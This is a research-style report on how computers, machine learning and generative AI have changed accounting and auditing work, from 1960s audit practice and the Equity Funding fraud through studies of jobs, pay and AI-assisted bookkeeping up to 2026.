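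Corrections to published accounts, known as restatements, offer more independent evidence, but they record errors rather than the hours spent on reconciliation. Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022) does not list intercompany errors among the ten most common causes, even when it excludes the many corrections by shell companies formed to buy other businesses. The tenth cause, asset valuation, appeared in 6.5 per cent of the remaining cases. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* found errors in classifying debt and equity in 27 per cent of restatements in 2025. A Center for Audit Quality study of 2013 to 2022, summarised by the directors' association NACD, found that errors involving subsidiaries and unusual transactions were less common than errors in ordinary business activities.

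These counts probably miss some intercompany errors. McCann's agencies had failed to record expenses, so a database might list a similar case under expenses. Audit Analytics also does not count small errors that companies correct in the current year's accounts. KPMG reports that 238 companies disclosed serious weaknesses in their internal controls in 2025. Problems in closing the books included poor review of account reconciliations, but KPMG does not separate out intercompany accounts. Serious published intercompany errors still seem uncommon, which is also what one would expect if staff spend many hours catching them before publication.

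### Whether the work grew, shifted or persisted

The claim that intercompany reconciliation work has grown has the weakest support. Groups that buy more companies have more possible pairs of companies to check, and many of Deloitte's respondents expected to spend more time on the work. But there is no public data series on the hours spent over the years, and the expectations of people who chose to attend a webcast on the subject can't replace one.

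Where matching software pairs most entries, staff work has shifted toward missing bills, disputed charges and adjustments that match no invoice. This follows from how the software operates, and the demand for dispute handling in FourQ's vendor survey is consistent with it. The size of the shift is unknown without records of how staff spend their time.

The best explanation for why intercompany reconciliation survived is that groups never standardised their records or made anyone responsible for settling the differences. Unconnected systems top the list in the Hackett survey, nearly three decades after large companies began installing ERP systems widely. The Department of Defense still lacks reliable trading-partner data, and McCann had a workable rule that its managers did not enforce. Deloitte's *Putting intercompany accounting on the straight and narrow* blames an "everything nets out"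 attitude, in which managers neglect the balances because they cancel out in the group's accounts.

On this reading, intercompany reconciliation survived for reasons that could change. If corporate groups adopted common identifiers and required their subsidiaries to follow one rule for disputed bills, existing software could do most of the remaining work, and the accountants who now do it would need other tasks.

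## How auditing changed when company records moved to computers

Company accountants reconcile a group's ledgers, and outside auditors then decide whether investors can rely on the result. Before computers, auditors worked on paper, picking figures in the general ledger, tracing each one back through a journal to the invoice behind it, and re-adding the columns. Computers made the addition almost free of error, but they moved much of the evidence onto cards and magnetic tape that nobody could read without a machine.

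The move to computers was quick. More than half of the computers in place in mid-1967 were less than three years old, according to Davis (1968) in *Auditing & EDP* (electronic data processing), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

### From printouts to programs

At first many auditors did not examine how the computer processed records. They took a sample of input documents and checked by hand whether the printed records followed from them. Auditors called this "auditing around the computer". It worked well enough when a program followed the same steps clerks had.

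The method can miss fraud because a program can treat one account differently from all the others. Davis describes a programmer who worked for a company that processed a bank's records and who sometimes operated the computer himself. He altered the program so that the list of overdrawn accounts left out his own, and then overdrew it. The bank caught him only when the computer broke down and staff prepared the list by hand. An auditor who checked a sample of the printed lines would have found no errors.

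Before computers, several clerks handled a payment, and one could notice another's mistake or refuse to help with a theft. A computer did all their work in a single run, so the checks had to be in the program or in the rules about who had access to it. Davis told auditors to find out whether the same person could both write and run programs, who approved changes to a program, and whether the program rejected unreasonable entries, such as pay for 200 hours in a week.

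Auditors can test such a program by feeding it invented transactions, some deliberately wrong, and seeing which ones it rejects. They also need to confirm that the program they are testing is the one the company used all year.

Davis thought auditors should choose between printouts and the computer based on cost and effectiveness, and that using the computer was seldom worthwhile for simple systems or small files. But he insisted that they always had to examine the controls around the machine. Many were slow to do so. EDP Analyzer (1977) criticized companies' own internal auditors for still tending to audit around the computer.

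### The Equity Funding fraud

Equity Funding Corporation of America, which collapsed in 1973, sold packages in which customers bought mutual fund shares, borrowed against them and used the loan to pay for life insurance. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), staff began recording fictitious loans and commissions as early as 1964, and from 1969 they also invented insurance policies.

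The company passed the risk on these policies to other insurers, which paid it about 80 per cent of the first year's premium in cash. In later years it owed those insurers premiums for customers who did not exist, and it raised the money by inventing more policies. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious.

Much of the publicity described this as a computer fraud, and Kalat's *Nervous System* still treats a computer system as central to it. The AICPA committee preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud". Grosman (1976), in *How to audit a known fraud*, agreed that people had exaggerated the computer's role. He worked for Touche Ross, the firm that audited the company after the collapse, and reported that until at least 1969 the fraud required only one false ledger entry each month or quarter, and no computer.

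For the 1972 audit, the auditors needed a list of individual loans that added up to the total in the ledger. Staff used the computer to produce one by listing the genuine loans repeatedly until the total was high enough. To hide the repeats, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Any line the auditors picked could therefore lead to a real file with a signed promissory note. If the auditors picked the same loan twice, staff gave them papers for another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged some. When the auditors wanted to write to the borrower of a repeated loan, the letter went to an employee or a friend.

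The auditors were testing a list that the client had made for them. When Touche Ross took over, the ledger showed about $108 million of these loans, but the detailed computer file showed only $43 million. An auditor who had added up that file with a separate program would have found the gap without opening any loan folders. The same check would not have exposed the fake insurance policies, because staff had put those into the computer file as well.

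The committee decided that auditing standards needed almost no change and that ordinary procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. For example, two subsidiaries' accounts with the parent did not agree, and staff hid the differences by inventing purchases of securities. But the committee belonged to the auditors' own professional body, and it did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. Annual audits had missed the fraud for about nine years before a former employee told a securities analyst about it. In May 1975 a federal jury convicted three of the accountants involved.

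### Specialists and audit software

The new work required people who understood both accounting and computers, and Davis thought finding them was perhaps the profession's biggest difficulty. Many firms had one or more staff members specialise. Compact's *automation and it audit* records that in 1971 the firm now called KPMG set up an Automation & Control Group with its own programmers. ISACA began as the EDP Auditors Association, and its *Computer Technology and Auditing* traces the organisation's beginnings to the need for controls as mainframes spread in the 1960s.

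Other auditors could use ready-made software. The accounting firm Haskins and Sells developed Auditape, which *generalized computer audit programs* describes as the most promising example of its kind. Auditors filled in specification cards and the program ran standard routines on the client's file, so auditors did not need to know how to program. NBS, the US government's standards bureau, later compared the features of seven such packages.

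These programs could total a whole file, list unusual items, compare two files that should match, choose a sample and print letters asking customers to confirm their balances. They took over arithmetic and copying that audit staff had done by hand. People still had to decide what to look for and what an odd result meant.

Touche Ross asked every holder of an apparently valid Equity Funding policy to confirm it. Even with audit software, the job occupied about eight people. Planning took about a month and the follow-up two or three more. Many people with valid policies never replied. The exercise showed that the company's own first attempt to separate real policies from false ones had been largely right. Grosman concluded that auditors facing a fraud should usually begin with a sample and extend it if the results are bad, although in this case the company also needed to know whom to bill.

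### Why testing everything can take longer than testing a sample

Auditors use samples because each document takes time to check. Suppose a company has 100,000 supplier invoices and 1 per cent of them are wrong. If an auditor picks *n* invoices at random, the chance that all are correct is about 0.99^*n*, which is 55 per cent for 60 invoices and 5 per cent for 300. The total number of invoices hardly affects the result, so a few hundred items can be enough even at a very large company.

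A sample is much less likely to include something rare. If a manager forged ten of the 100,000 invoices, a sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including any of them.

A program can test all 100,000 invoices for duplicate numbers, payments above a buyer's limit or payments made before the goods arrived. It will find forged invoices that break one of these rules, but it will also flag genuine invoices that look odd. If 50 invoices are wrong, the program might catch 45 and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, or about 1,000.

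| | Sample of 300 | Test of all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Items a person has to examine | 300 | about 1,045 |
| Time for each | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time | 100 hours | about 520 hours |
| Wrong invoices a person is likely to see | 0 or 1 | 45 |

The full test is far better than the sample, but it takes five times as much labour. The computer runs the test in minutes, but auditors then have to check the invoices it flags. The full test would take less time than the sample only if the program wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 650 correct invoices. Auditors can reduce the work by grouping exceptions with a common cause, such as one supplier that always bills late.

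A machine can save a great deal of time when it produces few false alarms. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites research by Christ and colleagues in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19. A count of sheep or boxes has a right answer, so auditors don't need to ask anyone to explain it, as they do with an odd-looking invoice.

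### Work that the law created

Congress caused some of the growth in audit work by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy trader Enron collapsed. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of listed companies. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group POGO, calls the act the last major American audit reform. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, a duty that took effect at the end of 2004.

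Before section 404 took effect, an auditor who distrusted a company's controls over payments could largely ignore them and check more payments instead. Section 404 requires the auditor to test the controls as well. In an ERP system, that includes looking for evidence that somebody authorised each employee's access rights.

In 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion. The companies estimated that complying with section 404 in the first year cost about $4.4 million each, including about $1.3 million in extra audit fees. If auditors charged $200 an hour, those fees would cover 6,500 hours per company, or a year's work for three or four auditors. Most of the rest went to the companies' own staff and consultants, so people outside the audit firms did much of the new work. The association's members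 were paying these costs, so they had a reason to emphasize them.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original rules with ones that let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. A 2009 study by the SEC's staff found that the average cost of compliance then fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. Companies had also had time to learn how to comply, but a fall of about a fifth soon after the change suggests that the original rules had caused much of the work.

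The effects of the law and the technology are hard to separate completely, because most of the controls that section 404 covers are inside computer systems. The table sorts some of the new tasks by whether each would exist without the law or without the technology.

| Task | Without computers | Without the 2002 law |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a yearly opinion on internal controls | Yes | No |
| Collecting proof that managers approved payments | Yes | Yes, but less of it |
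| Testing who can change a program | No | Yes, but less of it |
| Investigating exceptions from full-file tests | Very little | Yes |

Neither survey counted jobs. Later data show that audit firms kept growing, but not why. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) uses CVs from the 36 largest American audit firms. Its totals imply that audit and tax staff rose from about 54,000 in 2010 to 99,000 in 2019. Total audit fees rose from $12.9 billion to $18.1 billion while the number of audits fell by 6 per cent, so the average fee rose from about $2.7 million to $4.0 million before adjusting for inflation. Section 404 was already several years old by 2010, so these increases don't show its initial effect. Some of the rise in staff may come from more people putting their CVs online.

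### Machine learning in audit firms, 2010 to 2019

In the 2010s audit firms began to use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past examples instead of following written rules. Partners told Fedyk and colleagues that they used it to spot unusual entries, match invoices with orders, and read contracts and leases. Two studies of this period, both ending before generative AI, reach opposite conclusions about jobs.

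Both studies identify AI workers by searching CVs for terms such as "machine learning". Fedyk and colleagues compare whole firms by how fast their share of AI workers rose over three years. Law and Shen use about 407,000 CVs to compare local offices before and after each hired its first AI worker. The first column below gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI staff.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
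|---|---|---|
| Units compared | 36 firms | 648 offices of 163 firms |
| Staff | Audit and tax staff 3.6% lower after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% more auditors |
| Junior staff | 5.7% lower after three years, 11.8% after four | 4.7% more |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No significant change |
| Restatements | 5 percentage points less likely | No change overall, but serious ones 1.2 points less likely |

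The disagreement is partly about wording. Fedyk and colleagues write that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors", but they measured growth in staff numbers. Law and Shen point out that a firm whose growth slows may still be adding auditors, and the totals above suggest that most firms were adding them. Slower growth still means fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been.

Both estimates have weaknesses. The four-year result from Fedyk and colleagues relies on 117 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and the three-year result for all staff only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. When Law and Shen repeated the analysis, the finding held up poorly unless they controlled for both a firm's size and whether it belonged to the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. These two controls overlap heavily, which can make a result look stronger than it is.

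Law and Shen's own comparison may reflect which offices hire AI workers, since an office that is already expanding is more likely to hire both a data scientist and more auditors. To deal with this, they used the local supply of information technology graduates as an instrumental variable. This estimate implies that hiring an AI worker more than doubles the number of auditors in an office. That is about eighteen times the main estimate on the scale they use, and far too large to be believable. States with many such graduates probably had faster-growing economies, which would raise the demand for auditors anyway.

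Measuring AI's effect office by office is also a problem because partners in both studies said that firms develop their tools centrally. If a team in New York builds a program that every office uses, it may reduce hiring in Omaha, where no employee lists machine learning on a CV. Law and Shen would count Omaha as an office without AI, and its slower growth would make New York's growth look stronger by comparison. They reply that local offices decide whether to use the tools, but an office can use the tools without employing anyone who builds them.

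Timing might explain the conflicting results. Fedyk and colleagues found no effect on staff in the first two years, while Law and Shen averaged all the years after an office's first AI hire, many of them recent. Offices could have grown at first and cut back later. Neither paper tests this, so the evidence on jobs before 2020 is unsettled.

The evidence on quality is a little firmer. Law and Shen also found that offices with AI workers gave fewer false warnings that a client might go bankrupt. But their estimate for restatements involving the SEC implies a fall of 125 per cent of the average rate, which is impossible. Such estimates are imprecise for rare events. Both studies found that audits became no more expensive, and Fedyk and colleagues think clients received part of the saving. Partners told Law and Shen that they had not lowered their fees because the technology was costly and standards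 still required the work.

### Who did the new work

Between the 1960s and 2019, machines took over most of the arithmetic in audits, and auditors spent more of their time judging whether a system was reliable and whether an exception mattered. In the 1960s auditors expected to learn the new technical skills themselves, but by the 2010s much of the technical work went to people from other fields. Of the AI workers in audit firms, 28 per cent had studied engineering, 16 per cent computer science and 9 per cent accounting.

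Ordinary auditors' jobs changed only modestly when their offices began hiring AI workers. Law and Shen examined 34,839 job adverts and found that after an office hired its first AI worker, its adverts for the same job were 1.9 percentage points more likely to ask for skills such as problem-solving. About half of all the adverts already mentioned such skills. The office's adverts were no more likely to ask for machine learning.

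Junior staff were most at risk because they did most of the routine checking. Fedyk and colleagues found no significant reduction among managers or partners, and partners share in the profits when an audit needs fewer people. An employee of a Big Four firm, whom Law and Shen quote from an earlier study, expected few dismissals: "You probably just would not hire as fast as you would otherwise". If that is right, the change mainly hurt graduates who would otherwise have been hired.

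## Whether software lowered the demand for office workers and accountants, 1980 to 2023

Counts of clerks and accountants don't show how many there would have been without computers, so economists compare occupations, local areas or industries that adopted software quickly with others that adopted it slowly, much as Law and Shen compared audit offices. The results suggest that software did little harm to total employment but reduced office support jobs and slowed job growth for accounting graduates.

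### Occupations that used computers more

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen followed 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. He measured how far computers had automated each occupation by the share of its workers who said in household surveys that they used a computer at work. The surveys would miss a clerk whose whole job had gone to a computer, but Bessen reasons that somebody still has to run the software that takes over a task, and that automation very rarely removes an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010.

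Hours worked in an occupation with average computer use, where 42 per cent of workers used one, grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster than in an occupation where nobody did, after allowing for how easily the work could move abroad. In Bessen's best-known example, cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers' hours grew by 2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2013.

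Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other occupations. When desktop publishing software arrived in the 1980s, graphic designers began to lay out pages themselves, and publishers needed fewer typesetters. Bessen therefore ran a second test on each occupation within each industry, such as clerks in insurance:

yearly growth = *α* × (the occupation's own computer use) + *β* × (computer use across the industry) + other factors

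A negative *β* means an occupation grows more slowly when the people around it use computers more. The table gives three versions, with brackets around estimates that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Version | Own use (*α*) | Industry's use (*β*) | Net effect at average use, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +1.19 | (−0.80) | (+0.11%) |
| Allowing for offshoring | +2.39 | (−0.91) | +0.45% |
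| Allowing for offshoring and type of industry | +1.64 | (−1.18) | (+0.13%) |

Bessen's main result is the 0.45 per cent in the middle row. A draft circulated a year earlier (Bessen 2015) put the net effect at −0.07 per cent. Over the 33 years to 2013, computers would have added about 16 per cent to employment at 0.45 per cent a year and about 4 per cent at 0.13 per cent, but would have removed about 2 per cent at −0.07 per cent. The evidence fits a small gain or no effect, and none of the estimates shows a large loss.

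The evidence that computerised occupations take work from others is weaker than Bessen's summary suggests, because the estimate of this effect, *β*, is bracketed in every row. The adjustment for offshoring also leaves out jobs that moved abroad because of shared databases, since it attributes those losses to how easily the work can be moved, not to the software. Without the adjustment, the first estimate falls from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent.

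An occupation's growth might also lead to more computer use. Bessen found that computer use in one decade predicted faster growth in the next, while fast growth did not predict later computer use. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a third factor could still drive both, and Bessen describes the analysis as "not strictly causal".

### Why the gains went to better-paid occupations

Computers spread fastest among well-paid workers. In the highest-paid quarter of occupations, 70 per cent of workers used them, compared with 17 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter. Bessen explains this with the example of an accountant and a file clerk who both do some routine arithmetic. The clerk may do more of it, but an hour of the accountant's time costs more, so an employer gains more by automating the accountant's arithmetic.

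Computer use was associated with job losses of 0.43 per cent a year in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and with job growth in the rest. Administrative support and sales occupations, the broad group that includes bookkeeping clerks, grew more slowly. Bessen suspects that offshoring and company reorganisation explain this slower growth better than automation does, though both often depend on software.

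Pay also became more unequal within occupations. Bessen estimates that computer use accounts for about 45 per cent of the growth since 1990 in the pay gap between American workers at the median and the 90th percentile. The proposed reason is that new software takes effort to learn and the most able workers gain most from learning it. Workers already trained for the occupation might keep using the old methods for lower pay, while new entrants would need the new skills.

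### What employers asked for in newspaper advertisements

An occupation can keep the same number of workers while their tasks change. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues traced such changes through 4.2 million job advertisements in the Boston Globe, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal from 1960 to 2000, in *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (2018). A program searched them for 48 technologies, including early mainframes, programming languages and office software, and for words that describe tasks. "Bookkeeping" and "calculating" counted as routine mental work, "analyze" and "plan" as analytic work, and "selling" and "negotiating" as work with other people.

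Atalay and colleagues then compared advertisements for the same occupation, adjusting for year and length. An advertisement that mentioned a typical technology contained 0.061 more references to analytic tasks, 0.017 fewer to routine mental tasks and 0.125 fewer to work with people. Relative to the normal variation between advertisements, the difference for routine mental tasks was less than half the difference for work with people.

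Microsoft Office was the main exception. Advertisements that asked for Excel or PowerPoint mentioned more work with people, and most office programs were associated with fewer analytic tasks. College graduates have their greatest advantage in analytic work, so this affects who benefits. Atalay and colleagues built a model of how workers choose occupations and technologies, and used it to remove the inventions one group at a time. In the model, without any of the 48, the average worker in 2000 would have earned about 14 per cent less. The pay gap between college and high-school graduates would also have been smaller, by roughly a sixth of its rise since 1960. Microsoft Office alone slightly narrowed that gap and the pay gap between men and women.

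These figures are weak evidence about job losses, because the main version of the model assumes that everyone works. The evidence on spreadsheets is also thin, since only about one advertisement in 900 mentioned Lotus 1-2-3 and one in 2,500 mentioned Excel.

### Office support jobs and local employment

*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) gives more detail on later years, using more than 8 million online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. This official category, which includes secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers and customer service staff, fell from nearly 17 per cent of American employment in 1980 to less than 13 per cent by the mid-2010s.

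Dillender and Forsythe first compared advertisements that the same firm placed for the same job title in different years. When a firm began to ask for a new kind of software, it also asked for more education and listed a wider range of tasks, including some from finance, accounting, law and management. According to NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of the research, firms had begun to ask for more education before they added the software, and raised the requirement substantially in the year they added it and the two years after. Dillender and Forsythe accept that a better-educated local workforce could have led firms to ask for both the software and more education.

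They then examined what happened to jobs and pay in each commuting zone, an area within which most people both live and work. A thriving city may adopt software faster and also gain jobs for unrelated reasons. To account for this, they used an instrumental variable that combined an area's mix of industries in 2000 with the software that employers elsewhere in the country were requesting for each occupation. For example, an area with many insurance companies in 2000 employed many clerks whose work would soon require more software. They repeated the calculation with the industry mix of 1970, before computers reached most desks.

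The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in software use, the typical difference between areas in 2007. Ranges cover the two versions of the instrument, and brackets again mark estimates that could easily be zero.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Office support as a share of all jobs | −0.9 to −1.1 points |
| Share of office support workers with a degree | +2.5 to +2.8 points |
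| Share of working-age people in work | about +1 point |
| Pay of office support workers with a degree | +3.4% to +3.8% |
| Pay of office support workers without a degree | (−1.8%) |
| Pay of other workers without a degree | about −4% |

In an area with 100,000 people of working age, these estimates imply about 500 fewer people in office support and 1,000 more people employed overall, so other occupations must have gained about 1,500.

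The earlier draft by Dillender and Forsythe (2019) also found a loss of jobs in one group of occupations and a gain in total jobs in the area. Forsythe summed this up for the University of Illinois News Bureau as "some broader positive effects despite job losses". The 2022 version adds checks on the method. The 2019 draft reported that total wages per person of working age rose, but the 2022 introduction describes that rise as too small to distinguish from zero.

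The gain in total employment is harder to accept than the loss in office support. Office-heavy industries cluster in cities, and the study covers the 2008 recession and recovery, when cities may have done better than other places for reasons unrelated to software. The results largely held when Dillender and Forsythe left out the largest areas and when they used instruments unrelated to population growth. Still, three jobs created elsewhere for each one removed is a surprisingly large effect for office software.

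All the employment gain went to women with college degrees, and women without degrees had the largest pay losses. Only about 15 per cent of office support workers had a degree. Dillender and Forsythe suggest that women who would have worked in office support found other jobs, but they compared areas and did not follow individuals. The pattern would fit at least as well if graduates took the new jobs while women without degrees competed for fewer suitable ones.

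### Accounting graduates and software spending

If employers give accounting tasks to better-educated office staff with better software, they may also need fewer accountants. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, tested whether accounting graduates did worse than other business graduates in industries that spent more on software. They used a government survey that has recorded graduates' main subject since 2009. They matched 662,815 survey records of business graduates, collected between 2009 and 2019, to each industry's yearly spending on software.

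The typical industry spent 11 per cent more on ready-made software each year. The table shows the change in jobs and pay that went with an increase of that size. The pay figures are calculated by applying the published estimates to the same 11 per cent. Brackets are used as before.

| Subject of degree | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | +0.8% | (+0.1%) |
| Other business subjects | +1.7% | (+0.1%) |
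| Finance | +2.4% | +0.6% |

Employment of accounting graduates therefore grew where software spending grew, but about half as fast as employment of other business graduates and a third as fast as that of finance graduates. The estimated change in accounting pay is almost exactly zero. Friedman and colleagues describe it as weakly declining, but they mean relative to the pay of other business graduates. Unlike the occupation counts, the sample includes accounting graduates who work as managers and leaves out bookkeepers without a degree.

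As with the cotton pickers, pay helps distinguish a shortage of workers from weak demand for them. A shortage would have raised accountants' pay, but their pay barely moved as software spending grew. This is also evidence against the idea that companies bought software mainly because accountants had become scarce and expensive.

A growing industry might spend more on everything, and its growth might benefit finance staff more than accountants. Friedman and colleagues therefore controlled for equipment spending, and the gap between finance and accounting remained. Their strictest test compared accounting and finance graduates in the same industry and year. When software spending doubled, accounting pay fell by about 3.5 per cent relative to finance pay. This test rules out anything that affects all staff in an industry equally, but not a change that favours finance. For example, demand for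 investment staff could have grown fastest in the industries that spent most on software.

Among accounting graduates, older workers fared worst. Pay for the oldest quarter, most of whom were in their mid-fifties or older, fell by about 0.7 per cent with each 11 per cent rise in spending on ready-made software. Older finance and business graduates also did worse than younger ones. The roughly 2 per cent of accounting graduates with a minor in computing, mathematics or engineering earned around 1.5 per cent more with each such rise. They may have been unusually able students, so the minor may not explain the whole gain.

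Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues examined the whole American workforce in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), which supplied the framework Friedman and colleagues use. They compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linked the result to government records of individual earnings. Technologies that replaced labour reduced the earnings of the workers exposed to them, in offices as well as factories. The losses appeared at all ages, so the concentration of losses among older workers in accounting may not be typical.

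### The shortage of accountants

Accounting's share of business graduates fell from 22 per cent in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance's share rose from 10 to 16 per cent. Employers complained that they could not find enough accountants. Professional bodies and commentators mostly blamed factors that limited the supply of accountants, namely low pay, long hours, a dull image and the 150-hour rule. The rule requires candidates to complete 150 credit hours of college study to qualify as certified public accountants, which usually means a fifth year because a normal degree takes about 120.

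Friedman and colleagues cite research showing that the rule reduced entry to the profession. But it can't easily explain why the share of accounting majors began to fall sharply around 2015, because all but six states had adopted it by 2009. When they compared only graduates who worked in the same state and year, and so under the same licensing rules, finance pay still rose with software spending and accounting pay did not.

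They argue that students were responding to pay. In 2009 the median accounting graduate earned about $5,000 a year less than the median finance graduate, and by 2021 the gap was $17,000. If software spending grows 11 per cent a year for twelve years, it multiplies by 3.5. Their strictest estimate implies that this would lower accounting pay by about 6 per cent relative to finance. At the sample's median pay of $62,000, that is nearly $4,000, so software could explain about a third of the $12,000 by which the gap widened. Their other estimates give a larger share. The calculation assumes that the relationship they found up to 2019 continued to 2021.

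Friedman and colleagues compared pay in each state with the subjects that students there chose in later years. A 10 per cent fall in accountants' pay relative to finance was followed three years later by about 5 per cent fewer accounting majors per finance major. The effect was weaker after two years and not statistically significant after one, four or five. Between 1990 and 2021, the number of accounting majors per finance major fell from 2.2 to about 0.9. Even a 20 per cent fall in relative pay would have reduced that ratio by only about a tenth, so most of the decline must have other causes. The estimates also can't explain the part of the decline that came in the late 1990s, before the survey recorded graduates' subjects.

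The study also doesn't cover the drop in the number of working accountants after 2019. That drop was probably too fast for software to have caused it, since software had only slowed the profession's growth for a decade.

Weak demand for accountants could itself lead to a later shortage. If software holds down accountants' pay, fewer students choose the subject, and some years later employers have too few qualified applicants for the work that remains. Employers may also be slow to raise pay when they run short. Relaxing the 150-hour rule would then bring back some candidates, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would reverse the decline on its own. They expect it would help more to teach accounting students the technical skills that went with higher pay.

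## Accounting work since generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI programs produce text, figures or computer code from instructions in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, appeared in November 2022. Spreadsheets and ERP systems worked on figures that somebody had already read, entered and classified. A generative model can read a supplier's bill, choose an account for it and draft an email asking for a missing receipt, so it can do some of the work that earlier software left to people.

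### What accountants did with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried out one of the first field studies. In November 2024 and March 2025 they surveyed 277 accountants, nearly all of whom used the same company's AI-based accounting software. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. About 10 per cent of the accountants used AI in their daily routine and another 10 per cent had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

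The table compares accountants who used AI with those who did not. It draws on passages of the paper quoted in a 2025 blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*.

| Measure | Accountants who used AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported each week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less |
| Number of accounts used to classify transactions | 12% more |
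| Time taken to finish the monthly close | 7.5 days less |

The 8.5 points are about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, which accountants spent communicating with clients and checking quality. More accounts make the records more detailed. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. The average accountant took about three weeks after month-end to close the books, so 7.5 days is roughly a third of that time.

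The time saved on data entry is too small to explain the extra clients. An accountant who can serve the same clients in 36.5 hours instead of 40 has time for about 10 per cent more of them, not 55 per cent. AI may have sped up other tasks too, but accountants with many clients may also have been the most likely to adopt it. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), the public registration of the study's research plan, acknowledges that the firms in the data chose to use AI.

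To deal with this, they planned an experiment that would randomly assign AI help to accountants. In a pilot, accountants with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. That supports the claim that AI speeds up the work but does not confirm the 55 per cent figure.

More experienced accountants used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, the costs that belong to a period but have not yet been billed. They were also more likely to step in when the software reported low confidence in its answer, while junior staff tended to accept the answer. Even so, MIT Sloan reports that accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestion on uncertain transactions. In the survey, 62 per cent of respondents worried about errors and 37 per cent about job stability.

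Choi and Xie's data cannot establish their conclusion, quoted by the trade publication CFO Dive, that AI can improve accounting work "without displacing the professionals who perform it". If every accountant could serve 55 per cent more clients, the existing clients would need about 35 per cent fewer accountants. At 10 per cent more, they would need 9 per cent fewer. The number of jobs would stay the same only if clients bought more services or new clients appeared, and a firm's new clients may have left another firm. The registration lists the demand for accountants as a question, but its planned measures, which include clients, hours and staff retention, do not include the number of jobs.

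The study also contains little about clerks. An accountant who loses 3.5 hours of data entry still has 36.5 hours of other work, but some clerks do little except data entry.

In FinBalance, the 2026 test of models keeping books without an accountant, the best model got fewer than half of the balance sheets exactly right. Both this test and Choi and Xie's study of tools from late 2024 and early 2025 probably understate what AI can now do. *AI is rewriting the entry-level finance job* (Estrada, 2026) reports that James Tucker, who leads corporate finance at Boston Consulting Group, estimates that roughly 10 per cent of reconciliations resist automation. This is one executive's estimate, but it fits the experience with AI matching of group balances, where the disputes are left over.

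### Job advertisements at companies that hired AI specialists

UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* (May 2026) describes a study by Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and Stephen Glaeser of the University of North Carolina and Jens Böke of the University of Münster. They used 76 million job advertisements that about 6,800 public companies placed between 2014 and 2023. They defined an AI specialist as anyone whose job combined AI skills with accounting work.

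Each AI specialist a company hired was associated with about five fewer job advertisements asking for accounting skills and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that used more AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid roughly $425,000 less for their audits. There was no meaningful change in the likelihood of restatements, and tax forecasts became more accurate.

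The study covers machine learning and other forms of AI that came before generative AI. It also counts job advertisements, and a company that stops advertising may be keeping its staff longer or moving the work to an outside firm. A company reorganising its finance department might look for an AI specialist and cut its other hiring as part of the same plan. The study describes the effect on jobs as relatively modest so far, because AI roles made up less than 3 per cent of advertisements in each area of accounting.

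Law and Shen found the opposite in audit firms, where offices that hired AI workers later employed more auditors. Both results could be right. An audit office sells its work, so it can win more clients if it becomes faster or better. A company's own accounts department produces one set of accounts whatever they cost, so the price elasticity of demand in the earlier arithmetic would be close to zero. But the fall in audit fees suggests that some of the companies' savings came out of audit firms' revenue.

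### Headcount in accounting firms

CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* gives counts of employees at American firms that provide accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services.

| Job | Number in 2025 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 330,500 | +1.2% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98,500 | −3.6% |
| Tax preparers | 72,250 | −8.6% |
| Sales representatives | 28,010 | +78% |
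| Software developers, data scientists and IT managers | 28,060 | +111% |
| All jobs | 1,091,370 | +8.8% |

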